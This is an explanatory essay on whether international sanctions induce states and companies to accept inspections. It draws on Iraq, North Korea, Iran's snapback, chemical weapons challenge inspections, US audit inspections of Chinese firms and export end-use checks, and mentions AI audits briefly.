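# Do international sanctions work against states and companies that refuse inspection?

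## What sanctions and inspections are, and why a target refuses inspectors

International sanctions are restrictions that states or international bodies place on trade, finance, travel or other dealings with a foreign state, company or person, for political ends. Inspections are examinations by outsiders to confirm that a state or company is doing what a treaty, law or contract requires. When a government or company keeps inspectors out, other governments may stop its trade, freeze its money, ban its aircraft or close their markets to it, in the hope that the loss will change its mind.

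Most experience with sanctions over refused inspections comes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Whether sanctions work is now also a question for AI audits, in which outsiders examine a developer's models and safeguards, or how someone uses AI compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them).

### Senders, targets and purposes

The sender of a sanction is the state, group of states or international body that imposes it, and the target is the state, company or person it is imposed on. When the League of Nations restricted Italy's credit and trade after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League was the sender and Italy the target. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) distinguishes sanctions from ordinary tariffs by their aim. A tariff protects an industry or raises revenue, while the sender of a sanction puts a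 political goal ahead of its own economic interest.

Most sanctions do not come from the United Nations. Sabatini and Isard's *Understanding and improving sanctions today* (2025) counts 596 commercial, military and financial sanctions in force at the end of 2023. The United States led 47 per cent of them and the UN led 6 per cent.

Senders impose sanctions for different purposes. *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), by the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group of more than forty scholars and officials, divides these purposes into three categories that are still in use.

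Coercion means making a target change its behaviour by imposing or threatening a loss. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council tied relief (the lifting of sanctions in return for compliance) to Iraq's disarmament. Iraq resisted long-term monitoring for two years, then accepted it in November 1993 because it hoped for relief, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

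Constraint means making an activity slower or more expensive for a target that does not change its behaviour. Export controls on advanced chip-making technology for China are an example. Iacoviello sees little prospect that they will end, whatever China does. Signalling means marking a breach of an international norm. The UN sanctions that followed the 2012 coup in Guinea-Bissau signalled that soldiers should not take over a government, regardless of any effect on the soldiers.

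Successful coercion gets inspectors into a target's sites, where they can see the records and question the staff. The consortium found coercion harder to achieve than constraint, which can leave a target poorer but its sites still closed. A target that had been admitting inspectors may also respond to the pressure by expelling them.

Sanctions also differ in breadth. Comprehensive sanctions cover a whole economy, as the UN's did in Iraq from 1990 to 2003. Targeted sanctions fall on chosen people, firms or sectors. The "Magnitsky" laws, for example, let governments freeze the assets of individuals they hold responsible for corruption or human rights abuses. The Security Council has imposed no comprehensive sanctions since 1994, according to United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017). Targeted sanctions can still harm people and firms they don't name. Banks that cannot tell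 whether a payment might benefit a sanctioned person often stop serving everyone in the country. Iacoviello cites a study of the 2014 US sanctions on Russian companies, which found that unsanctioned Russian firms, short of credit, shrank more than the sanctioned ones.

A primary sanction restricts dealings between the target and people or firms under the sender's jurisdiction. The US embargo on Cuba, for example, stops Americans from trading with Cuba. A secondary sanction penalises a third party for dealing with the target. In March 2025 the United States announced a tariff that functioned as a secondary sanction, charging 25 per cent on imports from any country that bought Venezuelan oil. Sabatini and Isard expected it to fall mainly on China, Turkey and India.

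### Four kinds of inspection

Refusal means denying, delaying or limiting access that the target has a duty to give. A state without such a duty may decline an inspection, and that does not count as refusal, so it matters where the duty comes from.

A routine inspection is a regular visit to declared sites, usually under a treaty that the state has joined. Under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted in the *Standard Text of an Agreement* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), each member without nuclear weapons agrees to accept safeguards. The IAEA then negotiates the details with each state. East Germany's agreement, in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), let inspectors examine records, take their own measurements of nuclear material and check the instruments. It also provided for "special" inspections, which go beyond the routine effort or reach further places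 and information, for cases where the agency could not otherwise do its job. Some initial visits required a week's notice and others 24 hours, but a special inspection could not begin until the agency and the government had consulted, which a government could use to delay it.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, requested by another party to the agreement. The duty to accept one comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty whose Article IX gives every member the right to request such an inspection.

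The Security Council can also impose a duty that the state never volunteered for, as it did in Resolution 687, which set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire with Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, the burden of proof lay with Iraq. It had to declare its weapons programmes in full and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors thought necessary. The Council would decide on sanctions after hearing the inspectors' reports.

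Because companies do not sign treaties, an audit of their records rests on domestic law, a contract, or conditional market access, which admits a firm to a market only while it accepts inspection. Sometimes domestic law passes a treaty duty on to companies. For example, the US nuclear regulation *IAEA inspections* sets out how the agency's inspectors may check the facility information and inventory reports that licensed firms have supplied.

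An end-use check is a visit by the exporting government to confirm where a controlled product is and who uses it. The buyer's duty to allow the check comes from the exporting country's law and from promises the buyer made to get the goods. It is the weakest of these duties in one respect, because officials cannot enter a building abroad unless the host government lets them. They can, however, cut off the next shipment. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which exporters may send controlled goods only under licence. A buyer who turns inspectors away may be added to it, in which case the refusal itself causes the sanction.

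### Why a target refuses

The obvious reason to refuse inspectors is to hide a violation, as Iraq tried to do in 1991. That September, its officials tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents about the nuclear weapons programme. At Rashdiya, where Iraq had developed centrifuges for enriching uranium, engineers stripped the laboratory to its studs, removed the topsoil and built a replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium.

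Inspectors looking for one thing will see others, including legitimate secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how the United States began the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles by proposing inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time. American policymakers later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. A company has the same worry about designs and production methods that a competitor could copy.

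A government may also want to keep rivals uncertain about how weak it is. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortages, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise of help against a German attack. Britain was declining to take on a duty rather than breaching one, so this was not refusal in the strict sense, but a state that does refuse inspectors can have the same motive. The evidence is weaker for the more famous example of Saddam Hussein, who many people believed after 2003 had blocked inspectors to keep Iran guessing about his weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject that account, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for it in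 the Iraqi records.

Finally, because the other side wants access, a target can withhold it to extract concessions. In July 1995 Iraq threatened to end all cooperation with the inspectors unless the sanctions were lifted completely.

These motives mix, and governments rarely state the least flattering one. Iran, for instance, has cited the safety of its nuclear sites.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

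Coe and Vaynman turned the worry about secrets into a general theory. They ask why states so seldom agree to limit arms when both sides would save money by it. The usual answer is fear of cheating. They think this is incomplete, because a state can always prove its good behaviour by letting the other side inspect, so something must make inspection dangerous.

In their model, state A wants to stop state B from arming. B can stay closed, in which case A has only its spies and satellites, or open up to monitoring. If B cheats, it pays a cost k and acquires the new weapon with probability λ in each period. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. B keeps to a deal only if

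δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × G ≥ δλ × T − k

G is the value that the deal creates compared with its collapse, T is what B would gain by being newly armed rather than punished, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it. B loses it if the weapon succeeds and everyone knows, or if it fails and A finds out. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Better monitoring raises τ and so raises the left side. A therefore cannot trust the deal if monitoring falls below a minimum level.

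There is also a maximum amount of monitoring that B will accept, because what A learns may help it to attack B or win an arms race. Past some point, A would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep its word, so B will not allow monitoring beyond it. A deal is possible only if the minimum A needs is no higher than the maximum B will accept. Suppose, to use invented figures, that A must be able to catch 70 per cent of cheating, but anything above 50 per cent would expose B to attack. No inspection regime will then satisfy both, however honest B is. If being monitored did not endanger B, some level of monitoring would always support a deal in the model, even if B were strongly tempted to cheat.

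Iraq in the later 1990s is their hardest case. Inspectors had to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this sort. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had none by then, and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once the sanctions ended.

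Iraq blocked inspectors in 1991, when it was hiding a great deal, and again a few years later, when there was very little left to find. Refusal is evidence of a violation but not proof, and its strength depends on how often compliant states would also refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten violators and six in ten compliant states would refuse. An observer who initially thought a violation was as likely as not should then raise that estimate only to 60 per cent after a refusal. The US in effect assumed that a compliant Iraq would almost never refuse.

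The danger of being inspected also depends on how much inspectors need to see. The missile talks succeeded in 1987 after the United States dropped its demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections and asked for close inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Limiting inspections in this way is harder where civilian and military work look alike, because inspectors have to get closer to tell them apart.

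### When opening up is worth it

*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that intrusive demands mattered, especially after 1998, but argues that the main obstacle before then was Iraq's disbelief that compliance would ever end the sanctions. The timing of Iraq's disclosures is good evidence for this. When Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995, Iraq quickly handed over what it assumed he would reveal anyway. The new material made Western governments more suspicious and brought sanctions relief no closer. The two explanations are compatible, because a target can consider both the harm of letting inspectors in and what it expects to get in return.

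A simple rule puts them together. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from no study. Let S be the loss that the sanctions would cause if everyone enforced them fully, and p the share of that loss that survives evasion and weak enforcement. Let r be the chance, as the target sees it, that opening up ends the sanctions, and C the cost to the target of letting inspectors in, including whatever follows from what they find. A target that refuses loses p × S. A target that opens pays C, and still loses p × S if the sanctions stay, which has a probability of 1 − r. Opening is the better choice when

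p × r × S > C

If S = 10, p = 0.8 and C = 4, a target that thinks relief is very likely (r = 0.9) admits inspectors, because S × p × r is 7.2, which exceeds C. If r = 0.4, the product is 3.2 and the target refuses, although the sanctions hurt as much as before. The sender could double S, which raises the product to 6.4, or make relief believable enough to raise r above 0.5. It could also redesign the inspection, as the missile negotiators did, to bring C below 3.2.

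Iacoviello's overview lists much the same conditions: the sender must be able to impose costs, and the target must believe that compliance will bring relief and must lack other suppliers and markets. Italy in 1935 could still buy oil, which the League had left out of its sanctions, so S was low from the start because even perfect enforcement would not have cut off Italy's most important import.

The rule ignores military threats and the passage of time. It also treats the government as a single person who weighs the whole country's losses, when a ruler may feel few of them himself. Its parts may not be independent either, because a target that admits to old violations may lower r by doing so. But the rule shows why severity alone can fail. When r = 0, the product is zero no matter how large the sanction is. Saddam had come to see his position that way by about the end of 1995, when he told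 his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with the inspectors.

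## How the United Nations turns a refused inspection into sanctions

Iraq was unusual because the Security Council already had sanctions in place when it sent inspectors. More often the refusal comes first, and other governments then have to obtain a binding order to stop trade or freeze money. In nuclear cases they must win votes in both the IAEA's Board of Governors, where no country has a veto, and the Security Council, where five do.

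### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The procedure comes from Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to comply and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board's own penalties are small. It can cut off technical assistance and ask for equipment back, and it can recommend that the agency's full membership suspend the state's privileges, which takes a two-thirds vote.

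The Board has 35 seats and decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, so one powerful ally cannot block a decision against a state. In June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against, according to MyJoyOnline. But the Statute sets no deadline for reporting non-compliance to the Council, so the Board can delay. It did not report Iran until September 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

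Under Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state without proof of a weapons programme if the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. A locked building can be enough grounds for a report. If a government stalls over a special inspection, Article 18 lets the Board declare access "essential and urgent" and demand it without delay, even during a formal dispute. The VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six findings of non-compliance up to that year.

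### Chapter VII and the veto

The Security Council has no duty to act on the Board's report. To bind every UN member, it normally uses Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It first determines that a threat to peace exists, and can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport or financial links. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) votes against it, but an abstention does not block it.

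A permanent member of the Security Council can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones, such as whether to hold a meeting. In June 2026, China and Russia opposed holding a meeting on the Iran sanctions, but the Council outvoted them 11 to 2, according to the United Nations.

Much of the veto's effect comes while diplomats are still drafting a resolution. In 2006, according to the New York Sun's *Red China-Russia Plan For North Korea Drops Military Threat*, Japan drafted a resolution on North Korea's missile tests, with support from the United States, Britain, France and four other countries. China's ambassador had instructions to veto it. He objected to the finding of a threat to peace, the use of Chapter VII and the mandatory sanctions, the parts that would have given the text its force. The Chinese and Russian alternative called on states to "exercise vigilance" over missile-related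 supplies.

The Council cannot freeze bank accounts itself, so even after a successful vote, each member state has to write the sanctions into its own law to make its banks, ports and exporters obey them. When UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, the European Union quickly passed the necessary regulations (Iran Watch, 2025). A government that dislikes the sanctions can leave its rules unchanged. That would breach the Charter, but the Council is unlikely to punish a permanent member or an ally of one.

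### North Korea, 1993–94

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. By July 1992, inspectors' samples had cast doubt on this declaration because the plutonium matched neither the stated history of the fuel nor the leftover waste. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the agency could not rule out that the country had more plutonium, whether grams or kilograms.

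Nuclear waste holds traces of what a plant has processed, so the agency wanted samples from two sites at the Yongbyon research centre that seemed to be connected with waste. Officials had briefly visited one site in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building had another level underground. North Korea refused a second visit, objecting that the site was military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency replied that calling a site military does not exempt it from inspection, and later offered to discuss how to protect military secrets during the visit.

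On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, demanded access to both sites under the special inspection article. On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent, and told him to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. Blix replied that it still had to admit inspectors until the notice period ended. On 1 April, 51 days after his demand, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

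On 11 May 1993 the Security Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its safeguards agreement, but imposed no sanctions. Thirteen members voted in favour, while China and Pakistan abstained, according to a United Nations website. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, but still kept the two sites closed.

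In the spring of 1994 the United States proposed a binding Security Council resolution that threatened further action if North Korea did not comply within a month. The Christian Science Monitor's *At UN, China Stalls US Drive for Action Against North Korea* reported that China preferred a nonbinding statement by the Council's president. The Council issued a statement.

North Korea then began unloading spent fuel from its reactor. The fuel held enough plutonium for five or six bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. When the IAEA suspended its technical aid, North Korea left the agency on 13 June, though it remained a party to the treaty. Two days later the United States proposed an arms embargo and two stages of sanctions. It left economic measures out of the first stage, hoping to avoid a Chinese veto, according to The Independent's *Washington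 urges N Korea embargo*. Russia also objected, because it wanted an international conference alongside any sanctions.

North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and on 16 June President Clinton decided to send substantial reinforcements to Korea. That same day, former president Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang. Kim offered to freeze the nuclear programme and let the inspectors already there continue. In return he wanted another round of talks with Washington, light-water reactor technology and security assurances, according to a White House paper held by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026). Clinton suspended the sanctions effort on 22 June, before the Council had voted.

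The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its programme under IAEA monitoring, and the United States promised energy supplies and steps towards normal relations. North Korea could wait to satisfy the agency about its past plutonium production until it was due to receive the key nuclear parts for two new reactors. The agreement began to collapse in late 2002, and the reactors never reached that stage. Inspectors monitored the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years but never carried out the special inspection that Blix had demanded.

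China cast no vetoes in this episode because the United States weakened each draft to avoid one.

It is harder to say what the threat of sanctions achieved, because several things could have prompted Kim's offer. He made it a day after the Americans presented their draft, but also as American reinforcements were about to leave for Korea. He made it to a former president who had come to talk, and he hoped to get reactors in return. The first stage of the draft would barely have touched North Korea's economy, so it probably did not move him by itself, though fear of war or of the second stage might have. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* argues that Washington lost the initiative with the visit, while the Arms Control Association's article counts the whole approach of punishing North Korea as a failure.

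Pressure meant to widen inspectors' access also put their existing access at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty 15 days after the Board's first resolution, and it left the agency within days of losing its aid.

### Snapback: a veto in reverse

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme and close inspection. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore those sanctions without the consent of Russia and China, so paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 set out a procedure known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that another participant was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

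Paragraph 11 reversed the effect of the veto. Normally, a deadlocked Council imposes no sanctions, so the veto protects the target. Under paragraph 11, a deadlock brought the sanctions back, so a permanent member could restore them by vetoing the resolution extending relief.

The snapback procedure left open who counted as a participant in the Iran nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council, including its European allies, held that it had given up the right. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) were still participants when they invoked snapback on 28 August 2025. The Council did not adopt a draft resolution from South Korea or a later one from Russia and China that would have allowed more time. According to the E3, the sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

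Iran, Russia and China say that this never happened. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, sorts their case into three arguments.

The first objection is that the E3 acted in bad faith. The deal committed its parties to try to settle disputes, but the E3 went ahead with sanctions even though Iran had signed a new cooperation agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, which Iran said met the E3's concerns about inspections.

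The second argument concerns procedure. Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a complaint goes to a Joint Commission for 15 days, to foreign ministers for another 15, to an advisory board for 15 more, and back to the Commission for five. An unsatisfied party could go to the Council only after those 50 days. The E3 had started this process in 2020, but the Commission never met and nobody took the later steps. The E3 can reply that paragraph 11 of the resolution mentions only a notification and 30 days. Their opponents answer that the deal is annexed to the resolution, so one has to read the two together. This is the most awkward argument for the E3 because, when Iran began cutting back its commitments after the American withdrawal, they themselves objected that it had not exhausted the same procedure.

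The third argument is that the E3 could not invoke the deal because they had broken it first, by going along with American sanctions and imposing their own. Lawyers call this the "clean hands" doctrine. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly declined to dismiss claims on that ground, although it has not ruled out the argument at later stages of a case.

According to the United Nations' record, the British ambassador told the Council that the E3's step was "entirely legal". Sedehi focuses on how the disagreement affects enforcement, without deciding which side is right. A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the Iran sanctions. It adopts a proposal only if no member objects within ten days, so Russia or China can stop it from adding a name to the sanctions list or taking up a violation.

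The committee also depends on a panel of experts to investigate breaches. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members for the panel, but they were never approved. Snapback prevented a veto of the decision to restore sanctions, but permanent members of the Council can still veto measures to enforce them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, as Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported. The United States now wants to set up a monitoring panel outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

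### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses the usual rule at the request stage. When one member asks for a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, stops it. The request can name any place on the other member's territory, but the requesting government must explain its concern. It may, but need not, ask for clarification first. According to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, the OPCW's Director-General tells the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive, and the Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

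The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so, whereas a single permanent member can block action in the Security Council. The accused state can still slow the inspectors down at the site. It negotiates how much they see, and may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. It has up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them inside the perimeter.

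No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although governments have accused one another of violations. Syria was the obvious candidate. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the country's civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. Members relied on other procedures instead. The OPCW can investigate an alleged use of chemical weapons, and its Director-General can start some inquiries himself (International Peace Institute, 2017). With these procedures, no single government has to take the risks of making the accusation. A challenge inspection may expose the intelligence behind the accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have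 cleared it.

If a member refused a challenge inspection, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could do little by itself. Its conference of all members can suspend the state's rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention and recommend collective measures to members. In April 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights because Syria had used chemical weapons and submitted incomplete declarations. For sanctions that bind every country, the conference has to take the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria.

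## Market access that ends when inspectors are refused

Unlike the Security Council, which acts only when enough governments agree, a country whose market others want can act alone. Its law can make refusing inspectors an offence in itself, so its officials don't have to prove a hidden violation. The United States has three such rules. One closes American stock exchanges to companies whose auditors inspectors cannot inspect. Another restricts sales of controlled American technology to buyers whom officials cannot visit, and the third stops imports of food, drugs and medical devices from plants that turn inspectors away.

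### Chinese auditors and American stock exchanges

Companies listed on American exchanges must publish audited accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created, inspects the auditors. Its inspectors read the work papers from some of a firm's past audits, which record what the auditor checked and what evidence it found. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the board does this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong had always obstructed its inspections there. China objected that work papers might contain state secrets and that foreign officials should not investigate on its territory.

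The American board tried persuasion first, signing a memorandum of understanding with China's securities regulator in 2013. IFLR's *What new US-China accounting MoU really means* called the memorandum a step in the right direction, but full inspections did not follow.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 added a penalty. If the board determines for three years in a row that a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting auditors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, bans trading in the shares of companies that used those auditors throughout that period. Trading can resume once the board withdraws its determination, which it can do at any time.

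The penalty falls on companies that may have had no say in the refusal. When Chinese officials withhold audit papers and the auditor obeys them, the company being audited loses its American listing. The company could hire an auditor from another country, but if its business is in China, much of the audit would still have to take place there.

The board made its first two determinations, for mainland China and Hong Kong, in December 2021. The count began that year, so the earliest possible ban was in 2024. About 200 companies were at risk, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

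Congress later cut the three years to two, in a spending law that President Biden signed on 29 December 2022. China had already let the inspectors in by then, so the shorter deadline cannot have caused that decision by itself. But the Senate had passed a bill with the same change in June 2021, and Chinese officials negotiated throughout 2022 knowing that the ban might come a year early. The two-year period now applies to any new refusal.

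### How the board tested China's promise

On 26 August 2022 the board signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under the protocol, the board alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its inspectors could see complete work papers, keep what they needed and question anyone who had worked on the audits. Compliance Week's *'A step in the process'* reported that the board's chair, Erica Williams, promised "no loopholes and no exceptions".

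The board then tested the promise. It chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and did not tell them or the Chinese authorities of its choice until the protocol was signed. It examined eight of their audits, deliberately including kinds that China had withheld before, such as audits of large state-owned enterprises. When one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork, the inspectors added another audit to their list. They also asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, to see whether China would meet both deadlines, and it did.

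More than 30 PCAOB inspection staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. The team was over twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than normal, according to a PCAOB statement (2022). On 15 December 2022, the board declared that it had complete access and withdrew its 2021 determinations.

The test was demanding, but the sample was small, and the Chinese authorities knew that American inspectors were watching for obstruction. The Chinese securities regulator also kept a role in the process by arranging for witnesses to appear. The fieldwork took place in Hong Kong, and National Law Review noted that visits to mainland China would remain important if the system was to last. Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said much work remained to ensure continued compliance.

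Williams said the announcement was about access and was not "a clean bill of health". Her staff had already identified many potential deficiencies, she said, similar in type and number to those they usually found when inspecting a country for the first time. In the final reports, published in May 2023, the inspectors concluded that in seven of the eight audits the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

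The access has lasted at least into a fourth year. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the board. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the securities regulator's chairman and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). Inspectors were thus working on the mainland, which the 2022 test had not covered. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) adds that Washington was increasing its scrutiny of the agreement at the time. Because the visit was staged, it does not show that inspectors get every paper they ask for, but the two sides would probably not have arranged it if access had broken down.

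### Did the law cause the change?

Williams said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had reason to please Congress, which had just helped her agency succeed, so her claim needs checking against other explanations.

The timing supports her. Years of talks had failed to produce full inspections. The first determinations came in December 2021, and the board opened three investigations the following March. In April, four months before the protocol, the Chinese regulator began passing on the documents the board requested. GlobalCapital's *The week in review* reported that Beijing also moved that month to ease its rule on inspections by foreign accounting regulators. China therefore began to shift before the protocol, but only after the law was in force and the count had started.

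A rival explanation is that China wanted foreign capital in 2022 and would have allowed inspections even without the threat of a ban, to reassure investors. This is hard to separate from Williams's account, because the threat worked partly because China wanted foreign capital. But that desire does not explain why China refused inspections for so long before then, when its companies were also raising money in New York.

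A better objection is that Beijing now had less to lose by letting the inspectors in. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Inspectors would in future be unable to examine some of the audits that Beijing most wanted to protect. They still examined audits of state-owned enterprises that autumn, so the inspections remained a real test, but the departures may have made a permanent arrangement easier to accept. The law had probably prompted the departures too.

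The word "only" is therefore too strong, because no one can observe what China would have done without a deadline. The law was very likely necessary, and it worked under good conditions. In the rule given earlier, the threatened loss (S) was large for the companies concerned, although a second listing in Hong Kong could reduce it. They could have avoided little of that loss through evasion (p was high), because the SEC controls who trades on American exchanges. China also had good reason to believe that opening up would end the threat (r was high), because the board had published its three conditions and the law gave the board nothing else to decide.

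The cost C was also low, partly because of what happens after an inspection. An auditor with poor quality controls has a year to correct them before the board makes the criticism public. Serious cases can lead to penalties, and in March 2024 Caixin reported that the board had punished three partners of KPMG in China. But a bad inspection does not automatically get the auditor's clients delisted, whereas continued refusal would have, so even a firm with something to hide was better off letting the inspectors in.

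### Sixty days to allow a check, then sixty more

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out end-use checks on exported technology. Its officers in China depend on the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, and former BIS officials complained that the ministry had long delayed them.

BIS could already punish a buyer that obstructed a check. Its *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) made obstruction, including delay and false information as well as open refusal, a ground for adding a foreign party to the Entity List. But the rule required a "nexus", or link, between the buyer's own conduct and the failure of the check, so BIS could not list a buyer on this ground just because a ministry in Beijing never set a date.

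On 7 October 2022 BIS removed that protection with a new rule that allowed it to list a company because of a "sustained lack of cooperation by the host government". The law firm Paul Hastings pointed out that BIS expressly accepted in the rule that the circumstances might be outside the company's control. Matthew Axelrod, the head of export enforcement, set the deadlines in an accompanying memorandum. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes them in detail.

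If the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, it starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, which covers parties whose reliability officials have been unable to confirm. Exporters can still sell to these parties, but they cannot use licence exceptions, must get a signed statement from the buyer for goods that need no licence, and must file extra records. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS begins proceedings to put the company on the stricter Entity List, and exporters need a licence to sell to companies on that list. A company can go from being unlisted to being on the Entity List in little more than four months.

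The second step is not fully automatic, because a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whether to add anyone to the Entity List. Another law firm, Winston & Strawn, accurately described the policy as "automatic consideration". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* reports that Axelrod also allowed for extensions in rare cases.

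BIS put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. They included universities, research institutes and Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of flash memory chips. For them and everyone already on the list, the second 60 days began immediately. BIS also removed nine Chinese parties because it had verified them. Seven of the nine had been on the list only since February, which suggested to Akin Gump that a company could get off fairly quickly if it and its government cooperated.

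On 6 December, the day of the first deadline, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, told an audience in Washington that China's commerce ministry had become "more forthcoming". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reported that he would not name any company that officials had visited and warned that earlier improvements in China's attitude had not lasted. Later that month, BIS removed about 25 more Chinese parties from the Unverified List after completing checks on them. It moved nine Russian parties from that list to the Entity List because Moscow had prevented checks on them.

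The two governments faced the same rule and deadline. China still bought large amounts of American technology under licence exceptions and wanted to continue. Russia had already lost most of that trade to the export controls that followed its invasion of Ukraine, so the Entity List could restrict little more. The comparison is rough because the two countries differed in many other ways, but it fits the idea that the threat works only on a buyer that still has trade to lose.

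Completed checks are not always useful. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, recalled that Chinese officials sometimes gave her colleagues half a day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings*. She doubted that officers would be confident after such a visit that nobody had doctored the books. The removals from the list therefore show that China allowed the checks, but are weaker evidence that officials learned where the goods had gone. By contrast, the audit regulators had spent nine weeks on two firms and could choose the documents and question the staff.

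A buyer that has passed goods to a forbidden user also has little reason to allow a check, because it faces the Entity List if it refuses or if the officers discover the diversion. It gains from allowing the check only if the officers miss the diversion. The policy does give honest buyers a strong reason to allow checks, and it puts pressure on a government that is preventing them from doing so.

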